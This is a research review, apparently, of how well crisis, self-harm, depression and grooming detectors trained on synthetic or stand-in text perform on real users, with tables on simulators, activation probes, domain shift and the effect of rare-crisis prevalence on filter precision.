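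The real users in the study by Mehri and colleagues come closest to the right kind, since their conversations came from WildChat, where people talked to an AI for their own purposes. The team took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing and had 24 user simulators pursue the same goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best simulators, had a Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users of 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing, about 9 and 23 times the divergence between two sets of real users. On coding, it missed terse, businesslike users and added ones who used many greetings and thanks.

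Models that play users were too polite and gave overly complete messages in shopping, coding and counselling conversations, which suggests a general tendency, although people who ask for help with code aren't in crisis.

### What prompting can fix and what it can't

*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) tested whether changing the prompt could make simulated users of a conversational search engine more realistic. By default, the model wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, while real searchers wrote 12.8. The changes included an instruction to be terse, a loop that revised its own prompt, and examples of real messages. They shifted the averages, but a classifier could still tell real sessions from simulated ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.85 for every prompt.

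Other attempts had similar results. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human-like, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Gong and colleagues wrote prompts aimed at each gap they had found, and compared 100 conversations from the original prompt with 100 from each new one. The first sign of relief moved from 26% of the way through the conversation to 38%, closer to ESConv's 56%. Positive endings rose from 53% to 58%. But the information gained from knowing the counsellor's strategy rose only from 0.007 to 0.013 bits, still a third of the real figure. Three newer models also improved little on how clients and counsellors respond to each other. A prompt can specify when a client should start to feel better, but it seems much less able to make the client respond to what the counsellor just said.

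Retraining the model worked better for search. Zerhoudi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on real searchers' messages. They had it write several versions of each new message, kept the ones a classifier rated most human, trained on those, and repeated this for four rounds. The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.45, which is no better than guessing, and people who read whole dialogues couldn't tell real from simulated either. The held-out test covered only 82 turns. The researchers also describe an earlier system, DIAL, which similarly trained simulated users against a classifier to improve them for mental-health support chats.

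Fine-tuned simulators don't always do better, though. In Mehri and colleagues' study, one called HumanLM-opinion was about as close to real users as Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding conversations, but it scored 46.9 out of 100 on customer-service tasks, well below the ordinary models. Simulators therefore need to be checked against real users in each new setting.

For harm detectors, fine-tuning the simulator also runs into the original shortage of real crisis messages. Zerhoudi and colleagues needed real searchers' messages to start the process and more of them to train the classifier. A developer with that many real crisis messages could train a detector on them directly. With only a small set, a simulator that imitates the messages closely might repeat someone's words. If the developer fine-tuned on ordinary chats instead, the classifier's score could fall to 0.5 while the simulated crises remained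 as blunt as before.

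## Whether the mismatch makes detectors worse

Synthetic users are politer, blunter and more thorough than real ones, but a detector trained on them may still work on real users. It fails only if the features it uses to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones don't distinguish them in real text.

### Poor imitations and poor labels

An unrealistic feature does little damage if harmful and harmless messages share it. If every synthetic message has perfect spelling, spelling can't help the detector tell them apart during training. A detector that learns to treat giving away a pet as a warning sign may still detect it in a badly spelled message. This may be why MindGuard, trained on conversations with patients played by a model, did well on messages typed by psychologists.

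Real text can train a bad detector if the labels are wrong. PRIMATE is a collection of Reddit posts that crowd workers labelled for symptoms of depression. *SynSym* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a mental health professional relabelled some of the posts. The new labels agreed with the old ones barely better than chance (kappa = 0.09), so a detector trained on PRIMATE learns what crowd workers think depression looks like.

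The training set can also lack the borderline cases that matter most. *When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) traces most of the early failures of an IBM social-bias detector to its inability to reliably tell a sentence that uses a biased statement from one that only mentions it. The IBM team generated synthetic examples aimed at that distinction. A harm detector faces the same problem when a user quotes a bleak song lyric or asks how to answer a friend's suicidal message. It may learn more from a few hundred stilted pairs of examples that show the difference than from thousands of lifelike messages that don't.

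### A bound on the damage

Learning theory has a standard result about training on one kind of data and testing on another, which the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in its best-known form in 2010. For a detector *h*, it can be written as

error on real(*h*) ≤ error on synthetic(*h*) + *D* + λ

*D* measures how different the two kinds of text are. Two detectors that the training method could produce may disagree more often on one kind of text than on the other, and *D* is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. If some pair disagrees on 5% of synthetic conversations and 30% of real ones, *D* is at least 0.25. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on synthetic text and error on real text that any single one of these detectors can achieve.

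To prove the bound, we call that best detector *g*. The error of *h* on real text is at most the error of *g* there plus the rate at which *h* and *g* disagree there. That rate is at most *D* higher than their disagreement rate on synthetic text. On synthetic text, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

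Realistic synthetic text isn't enough, because the bound also includes λ. If a passive wish to be dead is labeled a crisis in the synthetic data but not by the clinicians who label real chats, no detector can match both sets of labels, so λ is large even when the synthetic and real texts are indistinguishable.

The bound's numerical value is rarely useful to a developer, though. Calculating λ requires labelled real conversations, and a developer who has those can test the detector on them. *D* is a worst case over every pair of detectors, including absurd ones. Suppose the method could learn a detector that flags 90% of synthetic conversations and 10% of real ones because of their punctuation. Pairing it with a detector that never flags anything makes *D* at least 0.8. The bound then allows an error rate of over 80%, even if the actual detector ignores punctuation.

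Even a small error bound can be uninformative when harm is rare. If 1% of real conversations are crises, a detector that never flags anything has an error rate of 1%. It would meet a guarantee that the error is below 4% while missing every crisis.

### How much synthetic text a probe needs

Theory gives no usable figure for how much worse the mismatch makes detectors, so researchers have to measure it. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained activation probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes (the subject of McKenzie and colleagues' probes), whether following a chatbot's reply could harm someone, and whether a reply does what the user asked.

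Four language models wrote the training conversations from either a general prompt, which gave only a definition of the concept and one example, or a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws at each size, and scored the probes on 6,462 conversations across 14 test sets. The main results are for probes on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The table gives the range of results across the four models that wrote the conversations, using detailed prompts.

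| Concept | Test sets | Samples before the score levelled off | AUROC with 590 samples | AUROC lost with only 80 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 110–170 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 110–350 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.01–0.06 |
| Reply follows instruction | 6 | 350 to over 590 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.08–0.21 |

To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with

AUROC(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)^−*k*)

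Here *n* is the number of training samples, *L* is the starting level, *U* is the level the curve approaches and *k* sets how steeply it rises. When *n* equals *m*, the fraction is one half, so *m* is the number of samples needed for half of the total improvement. The median *m* was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

The difference comes mostly from how much training on one kind of conversation helps a probe with another. Each test set represents one kind, such as a doctor's notes or an open-ended chat. When a probe trained only on synthetic samples of the kind in its test set, the median *m* was between 7 and 11 for all three concepts. When Checkervarty instead trained probes on every kind except that one, the high-stakes probes still made 95% of their usual improvement and the harmful-reply probes 90%. The instruction probes made only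 about two-thirds, since training on unjustified refusals does little to help a probe detect replies that contradict a document.

More synthetic data did not always help. With general prompts and Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, the average score for instruction following fell from 0.78 with 80 samples to 0.71 with 590.

### The gap that more samples did not close

Checkervarty also trained probes on spare samples from the test benchmarks, which the paper calls "real". When these samples came from the same kind of conversation as the test, the fitted curves approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. With synthetic samples of the same kind, the curves approached only 0.84 to 0.96, with instruction following lowest. Checkervarty reports that adding more of these synthetic samples did not close the gap for instruction following. Having a language model write new prompts after reading benchmark samples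 raised the level the curves approached by up to 0.23, but this requires already having samples from the benchmark.

This is good evidence that generated text can lack something that generating more of it won't supply. However, the "real" samples are from a benchmark rather than live chats, and some contain model-written or templated replies. They also share their source and construction with the test samples, so a probe could benefit from any quirk of the benchmark. The 0.99 is therefore partly due to training and testing on the same dataset, and a probe trained on a company's real conversations from last year might not do as well on this year's.

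For high-stakes situations, small synthetic training sets worked well. Probes trained on 80 synthetic samples with detailed prompts averaged between 0.91 and 0.93, while probes trained on 80 benchmark samples averaged 0.90. Probes trained on 590 benchmark samples did best, at 0.96. The synthetic-trained probes also benefited from benchmark samples, which Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training them. A developer with no real text would need another way to decide.

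Checkervarty suggests that developers estimate how many samples they need by listing the *K* kinds of conversation a concept covers, generating examples of each, and measuring *T*, the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The whole set then needs about 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*) times as many samples as a single kind. With five kinds and a *T* of 0.75, the multiplier is 3. The rule is accurate only to within a factor of two or three, and synthetic text tends to inflate *T*. Between synthetic kinds, *T* was 0.80 for instruction following and 0.98 for high-stakes situations, compared with 0.59 and 0.87 between benchmark kinds. The generated kinds seem to resemble one another more than the benchmark kinds do.

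None of the three concepts is a relational harm such as dependence. If examples of dependence in students do little to help a probe detect it in widowers, dependence would be like instruction following, and the probe would need many examples of every kind. Nobody has measured how much such examples help.

Another mismatch affects probes in particular. The replies in a probe's training data may be off-policy, meaning that they come from a different model than the chatbot it monitors. According to Checkervarty's summary, Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) found that the effect on probes differs greatly between behaviours, and that the method of generation matters most for behaviours defined by the intent of a reply rather than its surface form. A reply that names a suicide method is recognizable whoever wrote it. Deception is harder to recognize, because the same false sentence may be a lie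 from one model and an honest mistake from another. This mismatch is more of a worry for detecting manipulative replies than for detecting users in crisis, because no chatbot writes the real user's messages.

### From Reddit posts to chatbot logs

A mismatch can also hurt a detector trained on human writing. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector built at IBM from 40,000 Reddit posts. Posts from the SuicideWatch forum counted as self-harm, and posts from a forum for teenagers counted as harmless. On held-out posts, the detector missed 4% of the self-harm cases and flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones.

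The team then ran the detector on 20,000 user prompts and model replies from the company's internal chatbot logs. Only 30% of its flags were correct. Zhang and Ren write that such detectors become almost unusable in deployment because of false refusals. Their percentages imply the following counts.

| | Self-harm | Not self-harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 32 | 74 |
| Not flagged | 57 | 19,837 |

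Most of the detector's flags were false alarms because self-harm was so rare in the logs. It wrongly flagged 0.37% of harmless items, a lower rate than on Reddit. At its Reddit error rates, it would have raised about 350 false alarms instead of 74. But it was less sensitive, missing 64% of the self-harm items in the logs compared with 4% on Reddit.

Zhang and Ren suspected two causes: that the logs contain machine-written text, and that they cover far more topics than two Reddit forums. To test the first, they had a small language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Misses rose from 4% to 30%, while false alarms hardly changed. They argue that the paraphrases preserved the meaning, because over 98% had embeddings similar to those of the original posts. But in one of their examples, the paraphrase of a long, angry post scores 0.91 out of 1 for similarity even though it keeps only the hope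 that everyone will die and drops the lines in which the writer feels alone and wants a girlfriend. Some of the extra misses may therefore come from lost content rather than machine style.

To fix this, Zhang and Ren added reviewed log items to the training data. People checked what the first detector had flagged, and its false alarms became a third, "neutral" class. The new detector caught 83 of the 89 self-harm items, with 18 false alarms. This is a large improvement, but the added training items came from the same logs as the test, and Zhang and Ren don't report keeping the two sets separate. The test was also easier than live use, because they kept only items on which all five annotators agreed. IBM's guardrail system uses a self-harm detector trained on this mixture of posts and logs, according to *OneShield* (2025).

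The study used human posts for training and chatbot logs for testing, the reverse of training on synthetic users and deploying on real ones. Many of the SuicideWatch posts presumably came from people in real distress, but a detector trained on them still missed most of the self-harm in a chatbot's logs, which suggests that authentic training text is not enough.

### Synthetic, real and mixed training compared

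In 2023, Li, Zhu and colleagues compared classifiers trained on real and synthetic text across a range of tasks and found that synthetic training worked less well the more subjective the task was. Clinicians often disagree about suicide risk, so it seems a bad candidate for synthetic training.

Later results are less uniform. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a project in which three language models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias, which is fairly subjective. Classifiers trained on those labels performed as well as classifiers trained on human labels. But the models were used as annotators, so the result supports training on labels they produce more than training on text they write.

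The newest direct comparison in suicide detection is also the least reliable. In *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes*, Villagomez-Garcia, Martínez-Miranda and Rodríguez-González (2026) used 374 records of patients' brief answers at a first interview. They trained five kinds of classifier and scored them with macro F1, the average across classes of F1, which is high only when sensitivity and positive predictive value are both high. Every classifier got its lowest score, or tied for it, when trained only on synthetic data. Those scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.46.

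However, only 11 of the 374 patients showed no suicidal behaviour, so a program that labelled everyone suicidal would score about 0.49. The classifiers trained on the original records scored 0.48 or 0.49. Adding synthetic text raised one of them to 0.67, but the same type of classifier scored 0.53 under the final test procedure and recognized only 9% of the patients without suicidal behaviour. The patients' answers may contain too little information to show who is suicidal. One patient described themselves as "angry, explosive and prone to tantrums", and mental health specialists who read a sample of the answers scored 0.29.

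Kang and colleagues ran a much more informative comparison on symptoms of depression. GPT-4o broke each of 14 symptoms into narrower ideas, then wrote 18,254 short first-person statements about them, some clinical and some colloquial. The team trained the same small language model on these statements, on real posts, or on both. The real posts came from two Reddit collections, PRIMATE and PsySym, and from D2S, a set of tweets. The table gives macro F1 on each test set.

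| Training data | PsySym | PRIMATE | D2S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real posts from the same set | 0.811 | 0.643 | 0.603 |
| Real posts from the other two sets | 0.476 | 0.257 | 0.434 |
| Synthetic only | 0.778 | 0.557 | 0.518 |
| Synthetic, then real posts from the same set | 0.830 | 0.650 | 0.614 |

Kang and colleagues call the synthetic-only results comparable to those from training on real data. That is fair for PsySym, but F1 fell by more than 0.08 on the other two sets. The D2S score also overstates how well the detector would handle real messages. The D2S tweets are often figurative, as in "My mind is quite literally killing me", and the team had left figurative language out of the synthetic data to keep the labels clear. Before testing the synthetic-only detector, they had a language model rewrite the tweets in plainer, more clinical words. The detector would probably have scored lower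 on the original tweets, and nobody can rewrite a real user's messages this way without first recognizing what they mean.

Two psychiatrists rated how accurately the synthetic statements expressed the intended symptoms, and the average rating was nearly 5 out of 5. Statements this accurate could still leave out the way many people on Twitter talk.

Training on synthetic text beat training on real posts that came from a different source than the test posts. A detector trained on PRIMATE and D2S scored 0.476 on PsySym, while one trained on synthetic text scored 0.778. Part of that lead comes from the labels, because the team took its 14 symptoms and their descriptions from PsySym, while the other two sets use a nine-symptom scheme. But the detector trained on synthetic text also scored higher on PRIMATE, which uses the nine-symptom scheme. A developer who has only forum posts may therefore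 do better with synthetic text designed for the task, though none of these test sets contains conversations with a chatbot.

When asked to label the posts itself, GPT-4o scored higher on all three test sets than the detector trained on its synthetic statements. Training a small detector still makes sense if it has to classify every message at low cost, but the training did not transfer all of GPT-4o's ability.

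Earlier work on suicidal thoughts found that training only on synthetic data reduced accuracy more. *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2025) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write posts about 23 risk factors from psychology research. Two human annotators changed 10% of the model's labels. A classifier trained on real Reddit posts correctly classified 87% of other real posts, while one trained on the synthetic posts correctly classified only 72%. The second classifier also reached 87% on synthetic test posts, so a developer with no real test data would have overestimated its accuracy on real posts by 15 percentage points.

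The classifier trained on real posts did badly on synthetic ones, scoring 67%. Ghanadian and colleagues attribute such failures to gaps in real data. Their topic analysis found no posts about immigration, grief or anger in any of three Reddit collections. It's hard to believe that thousands of posts from or about suicidal people never mention grief or anger, so the analysis probably missed some. The style of the synthetic posts may also explain part of the drop.

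*Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, compared classifiers trained with and without the added synthetic posts. It found that the added posts made the classifiers' internal representations of immigration, family problems and financial crisis more distinct from those of unrelated text. This fits the idea that synthetic text fills gaps in coverage, but it doesn't show that the classifier catches more people with those problems.

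Training on a mix of real and synthetic text gave the best results in both projects. However, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection* (Arcan and Niland, 2025) reports that adding synthetic text improved sensitivity but could reduce precision without careful calibration. In Ghanadian and colleagues' 2025 study, synthetic posts plus 30% of the real training set gave 88% accuracy on real posts, compared with 87% for the full real set. The one-point difference could easily be chance, but matching the full set's accuracy with less than a third of its posts is useful when real examples are scarce. Those real posts came from the same collection as the test posts, so a developer whose only real examples are Reddit posts would probably get less benefit from them when training a detector for chatbot conversations.

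## How earlier detectors trained on stand-ins performed on the people at risk

Before language models could write training conversations, researchers who had no data from people at risk used other people's words, such as tweets from strangers who mentioned an illness or chats in which adults posed as children. A few studies later compared these stand-ins with the people they represented. The detectors were much simpler than today's, but synthetic conversations raise the same question of whether a detector trained on stand-ins works for the people at risk.

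### Followers, self-reports and patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested three common ways of finding people with schizophrenia on Twitter without meeting them. The first selected everyone who followed a support organization's account. The second looked for statements such as "I have been diagnosed with schizophrenia". In the third and most careful method, two psychiatrists read each statement along with the ten tweets before and after it, and kept only the users who seemed genuine.

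The team also recruited 88 diagnosed patients and 55 healthy volunteers, who donated their Facebook or Twitter archives. It trained one classifier on each source, using the 500 most common words and short phrases plus counts of words in categories such as anger and the body. The team then tested all four classifiers on the same 20 patients and 9 healthy people, none of whom were in the training data. The first AUROC column comes from cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on most of a dataset and testing on the rest.

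| Source of the "ill" group | AUROC within the same source | AUROC on the 29 people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Followers of the account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-reports | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Self-reports that psychiatrists accepted | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The classifier that scored highest on data from its own source did worst on patients, so a developer who chose by same-source scores would have chosen the wrong one. That classifier's AUROC on patients was 0.20, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing. When a patient was paired with a healthy person, it gave the healthy person the higher score 80% of the time.

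The words the classifiers relied on explain much of this. For the one trained on followers, strong signs of schizophrenia included "mental health", "stigma", "illness" and "mhchat", a hashtag for discussing mental health. Followers of a support organization use such words, but they include carers, clinicians and campaigners as well as patients. The classifier had learned to recognize people who talk publicly about mental illness. It flagged a healthy volunteer who had written about a "mental screenshot of notes", and it treated one patient's frequent swearing as a sign of health. The classifier trained on psychiatrist-approved self-reports missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

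The psychiatrists agreed well on which self-reports were genuine (kappa = 0.81), yet the classifier trained on their selection did no better than guessing. They could judge whether a statement was believable, but people who announce a diagnosis on Twitter still differ from patients who don't. Clinicians who approve simulated users one at a time have the same problem.

The test included only 29 people, so these figures are rough. The true AUROC behind the 0.51 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.74, but the fall from 0.95 to 0.20 is much too large to be chance.

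The difference in platforms is a bigger concern. All the stand-ins came from Twitter, while 99% of the posts from patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues treated the two sites' language as equivalent because word vectors from the two sites had a similarity of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy volunteers. But on a similar measure, the followers' tweets scored 0.91 against the patients' posts, and they present that as a meaningful gap. Some of the loss in performance therefore probably comes from changing sites. The patient-trained classifier may also have had an unfair advantage. Facebook data came from 83% of patients but only 58% of healthy volunteers, so the classifier could have improved its results just by telling the two sites apart.

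*Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020) found that depression classifiers also performed substantially worse when moved between platforms, and that confounding factors can make researchers overestimate performance. *Then and Now* (2022) points to another weakness of self-reports. Researchers often use a single disclosure to label posts from a long or variable period, so a classifier may learn to associate depression with things a person wrote when well.

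One remedy is to base the classifier's decisions on symptoms. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection* (2022) reports better transfer when models use the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Kang and colleagues' synthetic statements were also organized by symptom, and they too did fairly well on unfamiliar posts.

Simulated patients could easily have the same problem as the followers. The survey-based users that Claude played mentioned mental health conditions far more often than real counselling clients did. A model told to play someone with schizophrenia will probably write about schizophrenia and seldom about ordinary subjects such as a holiday.

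### Adults who posed as children

Online grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child to abuse them, is a closer parallel to role-played conversations. Lykousas and Patsakis (2020), in *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, explain that the standard dataset, PAN 2012, takes its grooming chats from Perverted Justice, an organization whose adult volunteers posed as minors in conversations with real offenders. Their work led to more than 620 convictions.

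Detectors score very well on these chats. The best system in the original 2012 competition identified predators with an F1 of 87.3%, and *Detecting Relevant Information in High-Volume Chat Logs* (2023) cites a later one that reached 99%. Some of that success may be spurious, because the harmless chats came from other websites and nobody had removed the cues that identified each site. A classifier could therefore do well partly by recognizing the site.

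The volunteers also changed what the offenders did. An adult posing as a child can't appear on a webcam or send pictures, so an offender who wants those things quickly moves on to someone else. According to Lykousas and Patsakis, the dataset contains hardly any such offenders. Ringenberg, in *The DVL in the Details*, adds that decoys and police officers are not allowed to make first contact, suggest a meeting or begin sexual talk. Because they want evidence, they often respond positively to remarks that would normally seem awkward or inappropriate.

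Chats with real children suggest that the missing cases matter. Powell (2021) studied 38 men in *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats* and found 72 tactics that followed no fixed sequence and focused mainly on requests for sexual activity. A detector that expects slow grooming in stages could miss some of those men. Offenders can also become suspicious of the officers they chat with, and Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2024) identified four themes in officers' chats that caused this in *Are You a Cop?*

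Two studies compared how well models handle the three kinds of chat. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) sorted four-message passages into moderate, significant and severe risk by how many of twelve grooming strategies human readers had found in them. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz, 2025) had a model predict the number of strategies in three-message passages. The table shows macro F1 from the first study, mean squared error on severe passages from the second, and the share of words missing from the models' vocabulary.

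| Who was talking to the offender | Macro F1 | Error on severe passages | Unknown words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real children | 0.67–0.68 | 9.1 | 21% |
| Police officers | 0.70–0.71 | 6.6 | 27% |
| Decoys | 0.59–0.60 | 7.8 | 31% |

The model was better at sorting passages by risk in real children's chats than in decoys' chats, but it made larger errors on severe passages, so it is unclear from these two measures which chats are harder. The difference in errors is small: after taking square roots, the model was off by about 3.0 strategies with children and 2.8 with decoys.

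The decoy chats also contained the most unknown words. Bihani and Rayz attribute such words to predators' coded language, misspellings and emojis, but the counts don't separate the offender's words from the decoy's. Some of the unknown words may come from the decoys, who are adults imitating teenagers and may use too many abbreviations.

Neither study trained a model on chats with decoys and tested it on chats with real children. They tested each model on new passages from the same group it was trained on. Both papers reasonably question detectors trained on decoys because of the differences between the groups, but the results don't show how many real cases such a detector would miss. The researchers have all three sets of chats, so they could measure this.

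A language model playing the child would probably leave the same gap, because developers train commercial models to refuse sexual content involving minors. A simulated user who agrees too readily or never pushes back will also draw different replies from the chatbot than a real user would, so a detector that reads both sides will learn from unrealistic messages on both.

### Distress in different groups

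A detector trained on real posts by people with depression can still misjudge people from a different group. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied 868 American Facebook users who had completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Half were Black and half were white, matched on age and gender. Earlier research had linked depression with frequent use of "I", "me" and "my", but in this sample the link held only for white users. Five themes of negative emotion, including self-criticism and worthlessness, were also linked with depression only in white users.

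The team then trained models to predict depression scores from posts. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Trained on posts by | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---:|---:|
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in depression scores, and 0.13 for less than 2%. Training on Black users' own posts did not help. This suggests that real data from a neglected group may not fix a detector's failures for that group, at least if the detector depends on features that earlier studies found mostly in other people.

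Two published replies dispute how much can be concluded from the study. In *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) finds it odd that the model trained on Black users predicted white users' scores better than Black users', and notes that the paper omits details such as the size of the training and test sets. Wang also argues that the team made weak use of its language model, BERT, by feeding its embeddings into a regression without fine-tuning the model.

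De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that Facebook is public, so Black users may have more reason to hide mental illness there and may say more in private, including to a chatbot. If so, the Facebook result would understate how well detectors work on chatbot conversations. But De Freitas also reports that many apps respond better to explicit statements such as "I want to cut myself" than to vague ones such as "I just want to suffer", so people who hint would still be at a disadvantage.

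*Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* found that the link with "I" holds in private chats with the counselling service krisenchat, where young people who used more first-person singular pronouns were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms. Girls and users who identified as diverse used these pronouns more than boys did, so a detector that relies on them could be more likely to miss symptoms in boys.

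The link between first-person pronouns and depression also weakens in languages that let speakers drop the subject. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that these pronouns were not an important marker in Chinese microblog posts. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found that they did not track the severity of depression in Korean speech, but all the participants had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which may have hidden the effect.

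A model asked to play a depressed user may well produce the familiar pattern of frequent "I" and self-blame regardless of the race or language specified in the prompt. Researchers could check this by giving simulated Black and white users the same range of PHQ-9 scores and seeing whether use of "I" rises with severity in both groups. If it does, the simulator has reproduced the white users' pattern in both groups. Researchers would also need human readers, because the automatic labels in *Empath* are wrong for some messages in African American Language.

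### Teenagers, jokes and old slang

Teenagers often use the language of suicide when they aren't suicidal. In *Triaging Casual From Critical* (2026), Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues analysed private Instagram conversations donated by Americans aged 13 to 21. They divided 1,224 conversations that mentioned self-harm or suicide into 2,019 shorter ones, each on a single topic. DistilBERT, a small language model, was 99% accurate at identifying messages that contained such talk. It was 89% accurate at telling whether the young person meant themselves or someone else, or was exaggerating, as in "This homework is killing me!" That accuracy rose to 91% when the model could read 15 to 20 messages together.

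These may be overestimates. The team roughly doubled the dataset with machine-made variations of the conversations, and the paper describes this step before it describes the split into training and test sets. If that was the order, near-copies of training conversations could have ended up in the test set.

The paper is also inconsistent about how common jokes are. The text reports 1,262 conversations about the young person's own self-harm and 498 exaggerations, but a table reverses the two numbers. If the table is right, most of this talk was joking, and training data for teenagers' chats should include many jokes about dying.

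Slang also goes out of date. In 2020, Lykousas and Patsakis considered the Perverted Justice chats too old for modern filters. In their own data, from the livestreaming app LiveMe, users got past moderation by altering banned words or using emojis. A language model playing a teenager likewise can't reliably produce terms that have replaced "sewer slide" since it was trained.

### How far the comparison holds

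Modern language models do more than count words, as Ernala and colleagues' classifiers did, so they would avoid some of these mistakes, such as taking a "mental screenshot" for a symptom. The old task was also harder in one respect, because schizophrenia may leave no trace in someone's posts, while a detector for suicidal crises only has to detect danger that the user has expressed in some form.

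Better language understanding doesn't remove the loss in performance between platforms. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* tested MentalBERT, a language model adapted to mental-health text, on 19,800 posts from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook. Its overall F1 was 0.918, but performance dropped consistently in the study's cross-platform experiments. MentalBERT is small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about the largest models. Those models could still learn to classify messages wrongly from examples that leave out whole groups of people, and they can't detect distress from a message that shows no sign of it.

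In another way, synthetic users are worse stand-ins than the earlier ones. People who announce a diagnosis on Twitter may be unusual among patients, but many of them really are ill, and all of them chose their own words. A simulated user's words come from a model trained largely on public text, where people who write openly about illness are overrepresented. Simulated users may therefore have the bias that Ernala and colleagues found, along with the model's polite and thorough style. Developers can partly correct for this by asking for users who swear, joke and talk about their holidays, but they would have to know which of those users are in danger.

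## Why balanced test sets overstate performance on rare crises

A detector's test score also depends on what share of the test cases are crises and how closely the harmless ones resemble them. In a typical synthetic test, half of the messages are crises, compared with about one in a hundred or fewer in ordinary use, so a much larger share of the detector's flags will be false alarms in use than in the test. Synthetic tests also tend to pair obvious crises with messages that nobody would mistake for one, which makes the detector look better at telling the two apart. A developer can recalculate the share of false alarms using the real rate of crises, but needs harder test cases to measure how well the detector distinguishes crises from similar harmless messages.

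### Two tests of Verily's crisis filter

Both distortions affect the results for Verily's crisis filter, which the company described in October 2025. The filter is an LLM judge, a GPT model with detailed clinical instructions. Of the 900 synthetic crisis messages in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, 91.1% state the danger explicitly, as in "I want to kill myself". The 900 non-crisis messages are about topics like appointments and billing. The filter missed nine crises and raised seven false alarms, for a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992.

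The researchers then tested the filter on 794 human-written messages related to mental health from Aegis 2.0, the Nvidia collection that Sword Health also used. Half of these were also crisis messages. Sensitivity held at 0.982, but the filter flagged 56 of the 397 harmless messages, so specificity fell to 0.859.

Now suppose the filter reads 10,000 messages, of which 1% are crises.

| | At the rates on synthetic messages | At the rates on human-written messages |
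|---|---:|---:|
| Crises caught, of 100 | 99 | 98 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 harmless messages | 79 | 1,396 |
| Flags that are correct | 56% | 7% |

In the balanced tests, 99% and 87.5% of the flags were correct. The drop from 99% to 56% comes entirely from prevalence, and the further drop to 7% comes almost entirely from the lower specificity. Writing the calculation in odds separates the two:

odds that a flag is correct = odds of a crisis before the flag × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

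At 1% prevalence, the odds of a crisis before the flag are 1 to 99. The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, is about 124 for the synthetic messages and 7 for the human-written ones, so a flag is much weaker evidence of a crisis when the message is human-written.

These projections assume that the measured rates hold in real use, which is doubtful. The synthetic test produced only seven false alarms, so the 56% could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 71% even on more messages of the same kind. The human-written messages probably didn't come from people in distress, since the paper's limitations section describes all its messages as simulated.

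The researchers ran two general-purpose filters on the same messages. The last two columns give the share of flags that would be correct at 1% prevalence.

| Filter | Sensitivity, synthetic / human | Specificity, synthetic / human | Correct flags, synthetic rates | Correct flags, human rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Verily | 0.990 / 0.982 | 0.992 / 0.859 | 56% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 0.419 / 0.882 | 0.999 / 0.899 | 81% | 8% |
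| Nvidia | 0.759 / 0.907 | 0.756 / 0.886 | 3% | 7% |

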